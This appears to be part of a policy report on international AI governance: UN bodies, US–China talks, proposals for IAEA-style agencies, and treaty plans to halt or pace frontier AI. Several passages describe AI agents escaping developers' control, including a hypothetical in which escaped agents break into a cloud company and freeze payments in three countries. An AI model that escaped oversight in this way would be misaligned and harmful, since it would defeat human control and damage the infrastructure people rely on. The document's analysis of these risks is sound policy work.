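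The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who will write a yearly report on the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every UN member, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting are to write a summary, not a negotiated agreement. Neither body can bind anyone or demand a developer's private data, but both include countries that have no AI developers and no seat at the G20.

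In the United States, the main national commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a dedicated board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company would not break the law by ignoring it. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law. The auditors could still be valuable if they publish their findings.

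### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, focusing on its military uses. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

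The current dialogue dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent discussed a formal way for the two governments to warn each other about risks such as out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by groups that no state directs, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

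Trump didn't sound eager to go further. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day of the September talks he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a separate channel for incidents.

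The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. The disagreement over the name probably does little harm, since the US definition covers the same systems as before.

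A bigger problem is that the White House did not define an "incident". Seven hundred agents breaking into a company would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a developer that lost control of one agent for an hour would have to report it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" and that nobody knows what notice each side would give. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to immediately report certain nuclear accidents to each other. Without such a rule, a government may keep quiet for fear of revealing what its AI can do or having to accept blame.

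In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries had agreed to establish the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

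Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would require a person to be involved even when an AI chooses a single target, while the second would let a general approve an attack in the morning and leave the AI to pick targets for the rest of the day.

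According to VOA, a US government broadcaster, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave little detail, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). By contrast, Trump, Xi and Putin put their views on nuclear war in writing, issuing a joint declaration in Shenzhen that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

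The talks are still worth having because they connect the two governments that matter most, and a direct call could be faster than going through any of the bodies in the table. But the value of the talks depends on what each side chooses to disclose.

### What Washington, Beijing and the IMF's head want

The Trump administration accepts talks but not international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Bessent says that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American developers to stay ahead. He argues that a rule holding them back would make the country less safe. Trump has been less consistent. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News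 that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussion of a UN institution for AI and opposed the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. China rejects calls to slow development, and its foreign ministry speaks of promoting AI and governing it together. A UN-centred system would also suit China because many developing countries want the same access to chips and models, and because its veto would protect it from any Security Council order. Its commitment to the present UN has limits, since the Shenzhen statement with Trump and Putin also called for unspecified UN reform.

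Georgieva took a third position at a panel in Bangkok, arguing that industry should largely regulate itself because governments are badly placed to oversee something that changes so fast. She also wanted society to have a say and the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, to take part. The IMF would contribute on productivity, jobs and financial stability. She compared AI to a Formula 1 race and asked how to build barriers so that a car that flies off the track "doesn't kill people", according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*.

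Anthropic's Jack Clark, on the same panel, wanted more mandatory rules than Georgieva did. He said that the toys he buys for his children are more tightly regulated than his work, and that companies can't be the only ones making these decisions. A large company may find new rules easier to afford than a start-up would, so his support for them is not purely selfless, but he is right on the substance. Georgieva's point about speed is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but not to let them decide whether a failed test should delay a release, because most of the people who would be hurt are not their customers.

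US officials had a different complaint about the IMF. Browne, the Treasury undersecretary, said the fund was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to good surprises such as AI.

### A hard case: payments freeze in three countries

Suppose an American developer is testing agents and some of them escape, as OpenAI's did in July. They break into a cloud company and lock its staff out of servers that handle payments in Poland, Thailand and Kenya. On Monday morning, wages and card payments stop in all three countries.

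The financial side would go fairly well at first. A Polish bank that owes $2 billion while waiting for $2.1 billion can borrow the $2 billion overnight from its central bank. At 5% a year, the interest is less than $300,000. A central bank that needs dollars may be able to borrow them from the Federal Reserve against the US government bonds it owns. This borrowing only works if the payment records are intact, as with the Bank of New York in 1985.

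Supervisors would also hear about the failure quickly, at least in Poland. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience, a bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. The FSB published a common format for such reports in 2025 so that authorities in different countries could compare them, but countries don't have to use it. By Monday evening the three central banks could know which cloud company had failed, but they might not know that AI agents were responsible.

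Thailand and Kenya could learn this from logs that the developer holds. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to the EU, so Thailand and Kenya would depend on someone passing the information on. If the agents ran on a model that the developer had not yet released, even the EU might have no right to a report.

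The three countries together produce about $1.7 trillion a year, or nearly $5 billion a day. If frozen payments cut output by a fifth, a two-day delay would cost almost $2 billion.

Stopping the agents would be harder still. The US government could act fast, as it did in June when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. But that order was an export control, and it is unclear whether the same law would let officials make a developer shut down agents running inside the United States. The other three governments could only ask for a shutdown. Poland could press the Commission to restrict the developer's models in the EU, but that would not remove agents already inside the cloud company. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, which could help study the model afterwards but has no emergency role. If the three countries asked the Security Council to order a shutdown,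 the United States could veto it.

The US–China channel would not obviously help either, because no Chinese system is involved. If the developer were Chinese, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the attack was an accident, and Washington could tell the others. Without that call, three governments whose banks were frozen might spend days treating an escaped experiment as an act of war.

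If the freeze lasted long enough for investors to take their money out of Thailand, the IMF could lend to the country within weeks. No existing body could make the developer pay for the damage.

Two improvements would need no new organisation. FSB members could require cloud companies that serve banks to pass on what they learn from AI developers, using the common format. The G7 ran a cross-border exercise in 2024 on a cyberattack against the financial system, and it could include AI developers and non-member countries in the next one. Officials would then know whom to call, although Thailand still could not order an American company to switch off its agents.

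## Proposals for new international bodies

A new international body could give countries like Thailand a right to know which AI systems foreign developers are testing, and perhaps a say in when to switch them off. But the developers' governments would have to agree, so a workable proposal has to offer them something in return.

### Five jobs and the organisations that already do them

Most proposals copy an organisation that does similar work in another field. One model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Its authors review published research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. A similar panel for AI would have less published research to review, because companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves.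 It would also have to work faster than the IPCC, which takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It would certify countries, and members could refuse goods made with AI from countries that failed certification. ICAO sets safety standards and checks whether countries enforce them. It can't ground a plane, but countries with valuable markets act on its findings. When its auditors found serious problems at Thailand's aviation regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and Thailand overhauled the regulator.

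The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine. Countries accept inspectors partly because of this help. The agency also knows what to measure, since it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

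Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and they have little reason to fight over the results because CERN publishes them. A "CERN for AI" would pool computing power in the same way, but its results could be valuable enough for others to want to steal them.

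In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to respond to AI emergencies. The Financial Stability Board works because its members run national regulators and can carry out what they agree on. Few governments have an official who can order a developer to shut down a model, so an AI board would have little to coordinate until more do.

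### The main designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another. The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Glenn (2026) summarises what a panel he chairs recommended to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) surveys experts on what a UN agency should do. China has already founded an organisation.

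| Design | Members | Powers | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably US allies, without China | Set standards, inspect, share benefits | Training that uses more than 10^26 operations | No bulk imports of the best chips |
| Belfield's allied project | The US, its allies and Western companies | Train frontier models jointly | None, as it does the training itself | Less access to chips for outsiders |
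| UN panel's convention and agency | All UN members | Warn, certify, license | Risk tiers and red lines, still to be defined | None named |
| Millennium Project's UN agency | All UN members | Certify national licences for non-military AGI | A developer's application for a licence | Cutting serious repeat offenders' supplies of chips and electricity |
| China's organisation | Any state that joins | Coordinate standards, training and joint projects | None | None, and no binding arbitration |

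### Access to chips as reward and punishment

Belfield proposes starting with national regulation. Developers would notify their governments before very large training runs and assess the risks, and the rules might later require them to get permission first. An International AI Agency would then check that countries were applying similar rules. At first it might only confirm that companies had published the safety documents they promised. It would send inspectors into data centres much later.

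The agency would have little power over a country that ignored it, so Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that lack IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The country could regain access by meeting the standards. Stockpiling would not help it for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

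This sanction would probably work best on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want many advanced chips and can't make them. It looks weaker against China, which has been turning away H200 chips that the United States was willing to let it buy. For most importers, a published standard with a way to regain access would be better than American export controls, which the government can change by letter.

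The fourth institution Belfield proposes is a joint project to train frontier AI models. He thinks CERN is a poor precedent because AI has military uses. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid for different levels of access, though that program is known for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. A simple sum of the ranks would put the allied project comfortably ahead but give feasibility too little weight, since the project can only be safe or legitimate if someone builds it.

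He also argues that allies could share a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which he thought would strain the finances of even the largest companies. That argument is weaker now that seven companies have signed commitments of up to $3 trillion. It could become stronger again if AI disappointed investors and half-built data centres came up for sale.

### A UN convention and agency

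Glenn's panel wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four steps:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and under control
- a framework convention, which would set shared aims and leave the details to later protocols
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

The record of framework conventions is mixed. Countries signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the layer. The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as Belfield would restrict chips. Having few producers helped, as did the fact that substitutes were being developed. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took another eight years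 to come into force. Advanced AI also has few producers, but no safe substitute is available.

Glenn says that national licensing and a UN agency must be in place before anyone releases AGI. The General Assembly could order a study fairly quickly, but it can't make the United States or China join the agency the study recommends.

Glenn also heads the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future, so its survey is not independent support for his panel's ideas. The survey ran for six weeks in late 2023, and 229 people answered at least one question. Respondents rated five models of global governance. The figures below are the shares who expected each model to be highly or very highly effective.

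| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by specialised AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to other UN bodies and the WTO | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and has no owner | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 41% |

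The ranking means little, because chance could move each figure by six or seven points even in a random sample of that size, and the Millennium Project recruited people through its own contacts rather than at random. Respondents also gave similar ratings to nearly opposite ideas, such as AGI without an owner and chips under international supervision, so the survey shows interest in global governance but no agreement on its form.

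Respondents agreed more about what a UN agency should require. Seventy percent gave nine or ten out of ten to an off switch that people or software could use if an AGI broke its operating rules. One respondent warned that an attacker could also use the switch. Others doubted that the UN could enforce anything, given its record on nuclear proliferation, landmines and greenhouse gases.

The survey covered only non-military systems. If the agency did the same, a government could avoid its oversight by moving a project into the defence ministry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closes a similar gap for most members by forbidding them to build nuclear weapons at all.

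### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese financial news site Yicai reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November 2026, and that WAICO had 38 founding members by then. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian news site Klerk says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it and may have confused the two.

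Each member has one vote on WAICO's council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, according to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the newspaper Kommersant. If all 38 founders took part, 26 could outvote China. But China hosts the headquarters and could become the main donor, since the agreement sets no limit on any one donor's share. WAICO has no permanent panel of independent scientists, although it intends to help coordinate technical standards.

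WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its main attraction is practical help. Sytnik points out that the UN can host talks among 193 countries but does not hand out chips or rights to models. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and will give 30 countries a weather-warning system. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for affordable access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China is short of advanced chips, so it may find it easier to share open-weight models than computing power.

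No G7 or EU country signed the agreement. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation could still influence how the world uses AI without any authority over it. A country that trains its officials on Chinese systems and adopts compatible standards may keep buying Chinese products.

Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese-led WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply, and may show whether a country can work with both sides. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If Washington acted on that warning, smaller countries would have fewer suppliers to turn to when one cut them off, and both organisations would have made them less secure.

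The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) gives the UN the central role instead. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and the text predates WAICO's founding. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. They call for common safety standards, more equal access to AI and clearer responsibilities for companies and governments.

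As evidence of urgency, they report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the rise must reflect greater press interest. They also blame export controls for weakening cooperation. This is China's official position too, but the controls do give China a real reason to distrust any agency that polices chips.

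### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons works much better for the equipment that trains AI than for what comes out of it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chips and data centres | Algorithms and trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from a few companies | Almost none, once someone has a copy |
| Visible sites | Reactors and most enrichment plants | The largest data centres | None, since they fit on storage drives |
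| Civilian value | High, but power stations don't need bomb-grade fuel | High, and the same chips serve both uses | High, and the same model can serve both uses |
| Ownership | Mostly governments at first | Mostly companies | Companies, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
| Speed of change | Slow | New chips every year or two | Better methods every few months |

Chips may be even easier to control than nuclear equipment because their production depends on fewer companies. Belfield reports that each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. A data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much as a large city, is also hard to hide.

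Civilian use is a bigger problem. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so inspectors can tell from a sample whether a country has enriched uranium well beyond what reactors need. AI has no such gap, because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in.

Private ownership makes inspection harder but not impossible. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears. Yet inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons regularly visit private chemical plants under rules that protect confidential information.

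The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on speed. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, but the number of chips needed to train a given AI model can fall quickly. If programmers get 2.5 times more out of each unit of computing every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train in 2026 would take about 2,000 in 2029. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres or accept that older capabilities will spread. Countries also didn't agree on the IAEA's model for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, and says the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms or scattered training reduced the need for huge data centres.

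Theft of a model is also harder to detect than theft of uranium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas an inspector can notice missing uranium. Glenn adds that uranium can't rewrite itself or outwit the people guarding it. An agency that controlled chips could therefore slow the building of new frontier models, but it could do little about a model that had already escaped or leaked.

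Some critics say the IAEA is a poor model because it failed even with uranium. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after leaving the NPT. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. The IAEA deserves only part of the credit, because American promises to defend allies also discouraged some countries from building a bomb.

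### All countries or a small club

At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for universal membership: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." An escaped AI agent or a market crash could hurt countries that had no part in building AI, so they can fairly claim a say in the rules. Countries also have less reason to obey rules that others wrote. India refused to sign the NPT because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device.

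A small club of countries can agree much faster than a universal body. If each country independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, five countries would all accept it 77% of the time, but 193 would do so about once in 20,000 attempts. Universal bodies can avoid the need for unanimity by voting, as WAICO can. Voting helps with budgets and studies, but a majority made up of countries without frontier developers still can't make the United States open its data centres.

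The club's supporters must decide whether to admit China. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of spying. Such a club could raise standards among American allies and stop them undercutting one another. It would do much less to slow the race, because each side would still suspect the other of pressing ahead.

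The IAEA combines a universal body with a smaller club. All its members meet once a year, but a board of 35 countries, including those most advanced in nuclear technology, makes many of the important decisions. An AI agency could reserve board seats for the United States, China and the main chip-making countries, and let each region elect the rest. Small countries would then have a say in decisions but no veto. This seems better than either approach alone, but it would require the United States to drop its objection to global governance.

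### The danger of a captured or overpowerful body

An international agency can end up serving one member. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. Trust in the inspectors fell when this became public in 1999. An AI agency would hold secrets worth far more than these to a rival developer. It would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it inspected, and some would hope to go back. Compulsory dues, a cap on donations and a waiting period before inspectors could join a developer would reduce the risk, but WAICO's agreement does not cap donations.

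A body that owned the most powerful AI would be more dangerous, because whoever took control of it would have no equally powerful rival. Belfield argues that an allied project would be harder to misuse than a national one because several democratic governments would share control. He describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it electronically. Stopping a system should take only a few votes, though, because a unanimity rule would let one captured member keep a dangerous system running. But once hospitals and banks relied on the project, the power to stop it would also be a chokepoint.

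The Millennium Project recommends putting UN software inside every certified AGI and updating it the way antivirus programs are updated. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed how much damage one mistake in such a system can do, and an attacker who controlled the updates might be able to take over every certified AGI at once. Only 29% of respondents gave the top rating to a related idea, continuous auditing through embedded software.

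In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. China could make the same objection to an AI authority if American companies kept their best models while it was being set up. An agency that inspected models but owned none would be easier for governments to accept, and would do less damage if someone took control of it.

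## Proposals to slow or halt development by treaty

An international agency can enforce only the rules that governments give it. Some proposed rules would stop developers everywhere from training more capable AI models, perhaps for decades, while others would only make them wait between models. The leaders of the largest AI companies now say they want some kind of slowdown, but they have committed to very little.

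### Halts, pauses, caps and pacing

| Type | What it stops | What developers may still do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work towards more capable general models | Run existing models and build specialised ones | When the parties judge it safe to continue |
| Pause | The same work, for a limited time | Run existing models and prepare to restart | On a set date or at a milestone |
| Cap | Training above a set size or capability | Anything below the limit | When the parties raise or drop the limit |
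| Pacing | Moving too quickly from one model to the next | Keep training better models, with waits or checks in between | It need not end |

Some people use "pacing" for the whole range of proposals, up to a full pause. The types overlap, since a cap set below the size of today's models works much like a halt. A cap on computing is easier to police than a cap on capability, because inspectors can count chips before training starts, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

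### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty for governments that decide to stop developing superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to take a risk that large.

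The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could admit other countries later. Neither country could achieve much by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not make other countries do the same, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

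The draft sets two limits on the computing that goes into training a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model freely.

The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous model.

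Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some universities and small companies. At 40% of their top speed, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit quite easily but would have great difficulty exceeding the upper one.

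The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, few enough that nobody would need permission to train it. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

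The treaty would ban research on better algorithms for general AI and on anything that would make compliance harder to verify. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

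Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a government or company still worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which could include sabotage and perhaps force. The treaty would therefore not remove the danger of attacks on data centres, although the two strongest powers would be on the same side.

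The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One condition for lifting them might be years of successful research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Governments might also first want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power. To make the first steps easier, Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages.

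The draft treaty controls the training of new models but puts far fewer limits on running finished ones. Scher and colleagues say this would not be enough once models could do much of AI research, and OpenAI's agents now complete almost half of the company's shorter research tasks on their own. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore also have to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

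### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a future that the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, and AI then improves more slowly. They pause development in 2035, when AI is about as good as top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

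Plan A lets companies keep adding computing power but tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that most progress comes from additional chips. One practical advantage is that governments can detect new data centres more easily than new algorithms.

The plan requires developers to make their ideas fully transparent to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, argues that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to assess the risks and to check developers' evidence that their systems are safe. Keeping research from foreigners could also push other governments to invest more in their own. Openness would spread knowledge well beyond the leading companies, including to countries outside the agreement, though they would still need chips to use it.

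A reader who debated the plan with Kokotajlo online thinks openness could be disastrous, because somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would then no longer help. The reader would allow only researchers with security clearance to see advanced work, and would station Chinese experts in American laboratories and American experts in Chinese ones. Someone else pointed out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and either could run it secretly. Kokotajlo is open to tighter restrictions if they gain political support and someone finds a way to limit the harm to public debate.

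Plan A's supporters also disagree about what to limit. One describes a version that would restrict chips but let research continue, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario includes a stricter option, Plan S, which resembles the halt that Scher and colleagues want. Kokotajlo says Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

Plan A proposes a shorter slowdown, which one participant in the debate attributes to an expectation that any such treaty will eventually collapse. It would therefore slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. But if Plan A collapsed after years of building data centres, a government could immediately use the chips in them to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in their draft, which lets existing chips remain in use. If the coalition destroyed those chips and the factories that make them, a cheating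 country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### What the industry has asked for

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask it to use those tools yet.

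The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the letter had 1,224 signers by the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was partly a statement of company policy.

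In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, he had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

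He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company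 that did this could still use its unreleased models to build better ones, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

The governments that would have to negotiate the third step were hostile. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China while the two countries discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

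On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for a US law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the principles would require frontier developers to assess the risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it. The principles would also have government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

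Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei also prefers limits on capability to limits on computing. A developer could not pass certain capability thresholds without making its models correspondingly safer, but he does not say where the thresholds should be.

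Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), it has also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January. That is a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

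Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because no outsider saw the original schedule. There is some evidence for the delay, though, since Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But telling investors about a delay does not oblige a company to continue it.

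### How much a waiting period would slow development

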